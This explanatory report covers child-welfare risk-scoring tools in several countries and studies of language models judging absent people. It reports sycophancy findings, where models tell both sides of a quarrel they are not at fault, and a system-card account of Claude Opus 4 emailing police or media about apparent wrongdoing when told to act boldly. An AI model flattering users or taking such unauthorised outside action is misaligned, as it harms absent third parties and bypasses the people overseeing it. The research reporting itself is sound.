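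Under the proposal, if officials helped the high-scoring babies, they wouldn't be able to tell whether a prediction had been wrong or the help had worked. If they did nothing, they would be withholding a warning that might be correct. They could have avoided much of this dilemma by waiting two years and then calculating the scores from the records that existed at each birth, because nobody would have had a warning about a particular baby while there was still time to act on it.

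Tolley also disliked the tool because she preferred local solutions and saw it as a top-down substitute for working with communities. ANZSOG concludes that the reaction to her intervention ended the algorithm's prospects in New Zealand. Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling* distinguishes the newborn study from the ministry's separate plan to try predictive modelling on reports of concern about children.

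In separate articles reposted together, Crampton and Dare (2023) argue that Tolley's decision to stop this work was a mistake that hurt children. Eric Crampton, an economist at the think tank the New Zealand Initiative, argues that one bad ministerial decision can do harm for a very long time in such a centralised country. He points out that the researchers took their work to an American county, whose example others could then follow. Tim Dare, the philosopher who co-wrote Allegheny's ethical analysis, calls the "lab rats" remark inflammatory rhetoric. Their criticism of how Tolley decided is fair, because a slogan can't replace an ethics review. But an observational study would have protected few children by itself, so the harm from stopping it depends on whether it would have led to a working tool and whether that tool would have helped.

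### Denmark: points for a missed dentist's appointment

The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe, near Copenhagen, developed a points system for finding vulnerable children early. The Eticas Foundation lists some of the weights:

| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Mental illness | 3,000 |
| Missed doctor's appointment | 1,000 |
| Unemployment | 500 |
| Missed dentist's appointment | 300 |

A missed doctor's appointment counted twice as much as unemployment. Danes reacted with anger and mockery. One joked about having forgotten the dentist and said that, as a single parent, they had "better watch out now". People could argue about these weights because they were easy to understand, while few parents could argue about a regression with more than a hundred inputs.

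Accounts differ on what Gladsaxe meant to do with the points and how far it got. Eticas describes a plan to take children into state custody before a crisis. Privacy International's *Danish central agency expands algorithmic administration* describes early intervention with flagged families and reports that the municipality had begun identifying children by 2018. In Ratner and Elmholdt's *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (2023), a manager at a Danish municipality defends prediction as a way to step in more gently, before a child shows any symptoms. Because Gladsaxe's purpose is uncertain, it is hard to say what its critics prevented.

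The Gladsaxe project failed, but Danish researchers went on building models. *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making* (Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues, 2024) used 195,639 referrals from 2016 and 2017 to predict removals. Its best model had an AUC above 0.87, compared with 0.76 in Allegheny and Colorado. Denmark's detailed records can evidently support a much better ranking than most American agencies have, although the model still predicts what officials decide. The result supports the view that Gladsaxe's failure does not mean that prediction fails in general.

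### England: a standard set in advance

Unlike these agencies, What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research organisation, decided beforehand what would count as failure. Its researchers used data from four local authorities to build 24 models predicting eight outcomes, such as whether a child's case would escalate to a formal protection plan. They published the results in September 2020. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the models scored above the required 0.65 on a measure called average precision.

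To calculate average precision, rank the children from highest to lowest predicted risk. At each child who had the outcome, note what share of the children so far had it, and then average those shares. If *m* children had the outcome and the *k*th of them is at position *r*ₖ in the list, the formula is:

average precision = (1/*m*) × Σ (*k* / *r*ₖ)

Suppose 2 children in 100 had the outcome, and a model ranked them 10th and 20th. The average precision is ½ × (1/10 + 2/20), or 0.10, but the AUC is 0.86 because most of the other 98 children rank below both. The researchers therefore preferred average precision for their outcomes, most of which affected 2 to 7 percent of children. Ten of their models had an AUC above 0.65, which they attributed to the "easy win" of recognising children who were not at risk.

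Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the machine learning models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their flags were wrong. Adding the text of social workers' reports didn't reliably help. The misses are the more serious problem, because a low score could discourage a social worker from following up a valid concern.

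But the models were better than guessing. Four in ten flags were right, while only 2 to 17 percent of children picked at random would have had the outcome. The 0.65 standard was also demanding. Allegheny's tool would probably have failed it too, because only about half of its high-risk notices were followed by a removal, even though removals there were more common than most of the English outcomes. So the English result doesn't show that these models were worse than the ones American agencies use, because researchers in the two countries used different standards.

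The four authorities had no working tool to withdraw, but in late 2019 the London borough of Hackney dropped a commercial system for identifying families who might need early help, because the system did not "realise the expected benefits".

Bristol's case took much longer to become public. The city council and the local police had built two models that scored children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation, using a database covering about half a million people. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that the police later wanted to score children across five council areas. They couldn't get the other councils' data, so they rebuilt the models with police records alone. Staff then noticed that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results, and that some recent victims of sexual offences scored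 below burglars.

The Bristol Cable (2026) found through an information request that the council stopped using both models in May 2023. Reviewers who wanted to test the models couldn't find the source code, and neither the council nor the police appear to have kept records explaining the decision. Gary Davies, who had led the project, says the harm was minimal because staff never relied on the scores. Debbie Watson, a professor of child and family welfare who has studied the project since 2022, thinks the models seriously affected some young people. Nobody can check either claim without records, and a child whom the models wrongly scored has almost no way to find out. *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (The Bristol Cable, 2026) reports that the council now uses prediction only to find young people likely to leave school without work or training. In February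 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced plans to use similar technology to identify at-risk children nationally.

### Who noticed, and what happened to children afterwards

In none of these accounts does a scored family find the fault. Caseworkers and reporters exposed the problems in Illinois, a minister stopped the New Zealand study, and researchers and council staff found the errors in England. The Danish protest came closest, because some of the people who mocked the points could have received them. Staff are well placed to notice when a tool misses a victim they already know. They are less likely to notice when it gives a safe family a high score, so faults that mainly hurt parents may last longer.

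Crampton's argument that withdrawing a tool leaves children less protected is plausible if the tool was working. In the Colorado trial, there were fewer injuries when teams could see a score, and an agency that gave up an equally useful tool would presumably lose that benefit. But the Eckerd study found no benefit, and neither did an analysis of 121 counties that used models after accepting a referral.

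There is very little direct evidence about what happened after agencies withdrew a tool. In Illinois, the parents of five-year-old AJ Freund beat him to death in April 2019, months after the state's child-welfare department had dismissed a doctor's report of possible abuse. Illinois Public Media's *Reports Highlight Problems with Illinois’ Department of Children and Family Services* describes his death and two official reports on the department. In his case, staff without the tool missed a child in danger, but Semaj Crosby had died while staff were using it.

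Oregon's statewide figures are hardly more useful. Staff sent 51 percent of reports for investigation in 2018, almost entirely before the tool was introduced, and Oregon DHS counts 47,298 of 97,058 in 2025, or 49 percent. That is a small change over seven years that included a pandemic, and the rates don't measure whether staff chose the right families. The tool's introduction is also hard to study because other changes happened at about the same time. Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* explains that the department merged its local hotlines and hired some 70 percent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare.

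Case histories also distort the picture of how often tools fail, because people write them when something has happened. A tool attracts little attention when it works without incident, or when it fails quietly, as Bristol's did for three years. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2021 ACLU survey in which 26 states had considered predictive tools and 11 were using them. Some of the other 15 may still have been deciding, while others may have rejected a tool or stopped using one. Case histories are unlikely to cover states that did so quietly.

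A better study of withdrawal would compare children in a state that dropped a tool with children in states that kept it. Illinois, Oklahoma, Maine and Connecticut had all adopted Rapid Safety Feedback, so researchers could have tracked children's injuries treated in hospitals in all four states before and after Illinois stopped using it. An agency could learn more by first switching a tool off in a few randomly chosen offices.

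## Language models asked to judge people who are not present

Even if a county stops using a risk score, it can't easily stop people from asking a chatbot similar questions. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from text and can answer almost any question, including whether somebody is a fit parent. In the invented referral, the teacher could ask one whether to call the hotline about the hungry boy. A screener could paste in the family's file and ask for a summary, and a neighbour with a grudge could ask for help wording a complaint.

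The boy's mother is a third party in all of these exchanges, just as she is when the county scores her children. Much else is different:

| | Allegheny's tool | A general language model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | County hotline staff | Anyone |
| Information | Linked public records | Whatever the user types, often one side's account |
| What the answer estimates | The chance of removal within two years | Depends on the wording of the question |
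| Effect of the answer | Can make investigation the default | The user decides |
| Record of its use | County logs | Often only the user's chat history |

Free text lets a language model consider details that the county's model has no input for, such as a teacher's remark that the mother's wages came late. But the mother isn't there to mention the late wages if the teacher doesn't know about them.

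### A court report in Victoria

In 2023, a child-protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a report for the Children's Court. The state's privacy regulator, OVIC, describes the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024). Police had charged a young child's parents with sexual offences, though not against the child. The court had already ordered the child's temporary removal and needed the report to decide what should happen next.

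The report described how the father had used one of the child's dolls for sexual purposes. It also counted the same doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided. The worker's manager approved the report. About a week after it went to the court, a lawyer for the department noticed its odd language and poor assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. OVIC found that the errors hadn't changed any decision about the child.

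The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, and a current one might well recognise what the doll meant. The failures around the model are less likely to disappear. The manager who gave approval missed a plain contradiction, whether because of automation bias or hurried reading. The department also couldn't see what the worker had typed. When Allegheny's tool showed false scores, researchers could recalculate the correct ones from the county's records, but nobody could reconstruct the exchange with ChatGPT. The worker denied entering personal information, but OVIC concluded that the worker probably had, including names, and so had disclosed the family's details to a foreign company.

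A review of a year's cases in the worker's unit found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use. Such signs prove little about any single case, but nearly 900 of the department's employees, almost 13 percent, visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. The department had no specific rules on using such tools at the time. OVIC ordered it to block ChatGPT and 14 similar services for child-protection staff until 5 November 2026.

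Other agencies are adopting AI openly. In February 2026, Iowa's Department of Health and Human Services began working with Google on VISION, a system for managing child-welfare cases and data, according to Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026). Aislinn Conrad, a social-work researcher at the University of Iowa who used to investigate child-abuse reports, warns that such systems could treat public assistance or unstable housing as signs of risk. She wants families to learn why a system flagged them and to be able to contest the flag.

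### Reading case files

Researchers often measure a model's answers by how well they agree with those of human experts. Two people who answered at random would sometimes agree, so the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of matching answers and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

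Language models do well when a file states a fact fairly directly. *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* (Qi, Perron and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify opioids, firearms, substance-related problems and domestic violence in summaries of Michigan child-maltreatment investigations, using 500 summaries for each. The best small model reached a kappa of 0.93 to 0.96 on the first three and 0.74 on domestic violence. Half the summaries in each set were positive, so these figures mean about 97 to 98 percent agreement on the first three and 87 percent on domestic violence. The opioid and firearm results are less impressive than they look because the answers counted as correct came from earlier keyword searches.

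It's harder to say whether a parent cooperates with social workers, because files can contain conflicting evidence and a parent who resists at first may cooperate later. In *Reasoning Language Models for complex assessments tasks*, Stoll, Perron and colleagues (2026) gave 29,770 social workers' reports from the Swiss canton of Zurich to a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They asked about mothers and fathers separately, and two experts checked 100 of the reports. The model's answers matched the experts' agreed answers 89 percent of the time overall, 93 percent for mothers and 85 percent for fathers.

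Stoll and colleagues attribute the lower figure for fathers mainly to the files, since social workers tend to have less contact with fathers and write less about them. The experts also agreed with each other less about fathers (a kappa of 0.65, compared with 0.71 for mothers), which supports this explanation. However, the smallest model in the study did slightly better on fathers. The 89 percent accuracy depends on treating "cooperated" and "no evidence either way" as the same answer, and it was 78 percent when the two were kept apart.

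The definition of cooperation matters more to parents than a few points of accuracy. Parents counted as uncooperative if, for example, they didn't follow professional instructions or "cannot be motivated to adopt new perspectives". A mother who rightly disputed a social worker's claim could fit that description. The social worker also wrote the report, so even a perfectly accurate model would only repeat the social worker's complaint about her.

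Errors can also build up across reports. Stoll and colleagues marked a case as involving non-cooperation if the model marked any one report that way. They built their method to study thousands of cases at once. Suppose the model wrongly marks 10 percent of reports about cooperative parents, and the errors are unrelated. A parent with one report has a 10 percent chance of a false mark, but a parent with five has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵). An agency that applied the same rule to individual parents would be most likely to mislabel those with the most reports.

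Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) also had trouble with long cases in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*. They worked with a large Canadian agency that was worried about staying involved with some families longer than necessary. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, a small model, whether each of 6,031 case notes about 100 families showed progress on an activity in the family's service plan, such as drug treatment. One researcher labelled the same notes by hand and consulted two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones.

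| Length of case | Kappa | Irrelevant notes marked as progress | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 145 days | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146 to 232 days | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233 to 387 days | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388 to 840 days | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

A better model or fuller data would probably fix some of the errors. The model missed the significance of a hospital's acronym and of "Form 1", a document that starts a psychiatric assessment. The researchers had also removed people's names, so when the plan asked the father to do something, the model would count a note about anyone doing it.

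Other notes had no clear answer for a model to find. One plan called for separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating, and the agency's own staff had to discuss whether that counted as progress. In the longest cases, the plan often no longer reflected what the family most needed because new problems had come up, such as a house arrest that kept a parent from visiting the child. Moon and colleagues think models could help workers find themes in a large file but would leave the judgment about a family's progress to the workers.

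### Ranking people for scarce help

Agencies that can't help everyone must also decide who comes first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this task with real questionnaires from homeless people in St. Louis. Unlike the boy's family, these households had asked for help, but they had no part in the comparison.

To keep the answers confidential, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers. A model received the answers of two households at a time and named the one that should get longer-term housing. The researchers compared about 40 percent of the possible pairs and turned the results into a ranking. Their method is closely related to a standard model in which each household *i* has a strength *θ*ᵢ and wins against household *j* with this probability:

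*θ*ᵢ / (*θ*ᵢ + *θ*ⱼ)

A household therefore ranks highly if it wins often, especially against others that also win often. The researchers produced each ranking twice and measured how similar the two were, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 no relationship:

| Households | Llama 3, first and second run | DeepSeek, first and second run |
|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
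| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the next, even though its answers hadn't changed. The random selection of pairs probably doesn't explain this, because each single adult was compared with about 130 others in every run.

The models' rankings also barely agreed with the city's official vulnerability scores. This is weaker evidence against the models, because the official scores were poor at predicting who received intensive help, with an AUC of only about 0.53 for families.

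Pokharel and colleagues also tested eight models, most of them much larger, on ten pairs of already public household profiles. Each model usually gave the same answer when asked again about a pair, but the models didn't all follow the same principle. Given only predictions of who would become homeless again, seven tended to favour the household more likely to do well, while GPT-3.5 favoured the one at greater risk. An agency could therefore reverse its policy just by switching models. GPT-4 at first refused to choose on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, but it answered when the researchers kept asking, so a refusal may give an absent person little protection.

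These models are all old now, and newer ones may rank households more consistently. But even a perfectly consistent ranking wouldn't settle whether the neediest household should come first.

### Asking a model to build the score

An analyst at an agency might instead ask a language model to write the code for a predictive risk model. A mistake in the code would affect every family the agency scored. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models would avoid the problem of selective labels. Past investigations changed what happened to families, so a model trained on all the records can rate a family as safe when a visit had helped it.

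They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a data dictionary and ten rows of invented hotline records, patterned on Allegheny's, and asked for code to predict new referrals. Correct code would predict what happens if nobody investigates, and training only on screened-out referrals was one of the accepted solutions. The whole study, which also covered health care and job training, produced 9,240 responses. For child welfare, the share with correct code was:

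| What the request included | Six older models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| A general description | 0% | 23% |
| How screening affects outcomes and how staff will use the predictions | 51% | 100% |
| The exact target, assumption and method | 99% | 100% |

Newer models can evidently produce the solution but often don't unless the request points towards the problem. With only the general description, 23 percent of responses contained correct code, and almost all of these came from two models. Claude Opus 5.5 produced correct code in 24 of 30 responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 7 of 30, while the other three models did so in 3 of 90 combined.

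In 57 percent of the newer models' responses to the general description, the text mentioned the problem but the code didn't solve it. Most of these responses warned that the code wouldn't predict what happens without an investigation. A careful analyst could act on that warning, but analysts may not question a model's choices. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI assistant to favour.

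These results are encouraging for an agency whose analysts understand the problem, but worrying for one that hopes to rely on the model instead. Even correct code uses a proxy target, a new referral, and relies on the untestable assumption that the records leave out nothing important. When the request specified the method, only 36 percent of the newer models' child-welfare responses named any such assumption.

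### Two sides, one assistant

People can consult an assistant about a private quarrel without involving any agency. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In a quarrel, that agreement may harm the person who isn't there.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used two versions of each, one from the point of view of the writer, whom the forum's readers had judged not at fault, and one from the other person's. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. Language models had to say whether the writer of each version was at fault, without explaining why.

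The table gives the share of conflicts in which a model told both sides they weren't at fault. Most people use the consumer apps, while researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software developers.

| Model | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

So if both people in each of 100 quarrels had asked ChatGPT's app, it would have cleared both people in about 45 of them. Some of those answers may be defensible, because two people can argue without either doing anything very wrong, and the forced choice had no option for that. Reddit's readers also aren't an authority on family life. But the large differences between the apps and the APIs are hard to explain by the conflicts, because every model received the same ones.

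Klem and Peters also let the models reply freely to 1,000 people whom readers had judged to be at fault. ChatGPT's app accepted the writer's view of the situation in about 93 percent of its replies. Another language model scored the replies, and the figure is probably too high. In a sample where two human raters agreed, the scoring model marked 52 percent of replies as accepting the writer's view, while the raters marked 30 percent.

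Myra Cheng and her co-authors, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026), found that people who discussed a conflict with a more agreeable model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it still made people's choices more accurate on average where there was a correct answer, and made people more confident. The paper acknowledges that the effects could be worse in conflicts between groups, and its experiment wasn't about judging an absent person.

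This tendency could most easily affect a child-protection agency through custody disputes. Each parent might describe the other to an assistant, be told that the worry is justified and call the hotline. Calls from parents in custody disputes were one reason Allegheny stopped predicting new referrals. Nobody appears to have measured whether assistants are adding to these calls.

### What developers ask of their models

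AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing "serious harm to users or others" among the company's goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour, so the Model Spec is evidence of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not of how they actually behave.

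OpenAI reorganised the rules in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes the first as the foundation. In a conversation about the boy's mother, the model can ask the user what they want but can't ask her. Her protection comes mainly from harm minimisation.

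Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the model should follow instructions only from certain people, such as users, but should care about everyone's wellbeing. It also lists consent as a factor to weigh, so a risk that falls only on people who accepted it counts for less than one imposed on someone who didn't, such as the mother.

Such rules work best against obviously harmful requests, such as one to invent an accusation. They are much weaker when the user sincerely gives a one-sided account. If the father asks whether the mother is neglecting the boy, and leaves out that he has stopped paying child support, the request looks entirely reasonable. A good answer would point out that it is based on only one side's account, separate what the father saw from what he concluded, and ask how the mother might explain what he saw. Klem and Peters allowed only a bare verdict in their two-sided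 test, so their results can't show how often assistants would answer this way unprompted.

### Whether a model should report suspected abuse

If the father instead tells an assistant that he hit the boy last night, the model may, under OpenAI's 2025 rules, express concern and suggest where to find help, but it shouldn't intervene directly without first consulting the user or another appropriate party. OpenAI reasons that a model seldom knows the full context and that reporting an innocent person to the authorities could do serious harm.

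In its constitution, Anthropic accepts in principle that a model might report severe wrongdoing to outsiders once it has exhausted other options, but for now it asks Claude to rule this out unless someone has authorised it. Anthropic doesn't yet trust the model's judgment enough, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude can still raise concerns or refuse to continue. The company has reason to be careful, because in tests described in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the police or the media about apparent wrongdoing when testers gave it tools and told it to act boldly.

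These rules apply to the model, not to the company. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that after this review it may tell the police about an imminent threat.

The best argument for letting models report is that a child may tell nobody else. If the boy told a human tutor that his uncle beat him, the tutor would often have a legal duty to call the hotline. It seems strange for the child to lose this protection because his tutor is software. A model could also pass on his exact words, which a person might misremember.

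The main argument against is the number of mistakes. Suppose that in a million conversations about family life, 1,000 involve a child in serious danger. A model that recognised 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the others would send:

- 900 correct reports
- 9,990 mistaken ones

Hotline staff would sort through eleven false alarms for each real one. Some would come from people writing fiction, and others from people who had staged a conversation to get an enemy investigated. The false alarms could also affect a family's later scores, since Allegheny's model counts recent referrals. Parents who wanted help with their temper or drinking might stop asking for it.

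Human reporters make mistakes too, and the law doesn't expect them to be certain. But a teacher who sees a student every day can look at his arms, ask him another question, and explain herself to an investigator. If she is too quick to suspect neglect, she affects families at one school, while the same flaw in a widely used model would affect families wherever it is used.

For now, the companies' restraint seems right when the user is an adult. The model can give a worried teacher the hotline number, explain her legal duty and help her write down what she saw without adding guesses. It can also advise the father who hit his son on how to keep the boy safe that night, though the boy's safety then depends on his father following the advice.

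The case for restraint is weaker when the user is a child, who may be too frightened to call anyone. A school that provides an AI tutor could, after telling pupils and parents, have it pass worrying conversations to a staff member who knows the child. The staff member could talk to the child before deciding whether to call the hotline, but this would protect the child only if someone read the conversation in time.
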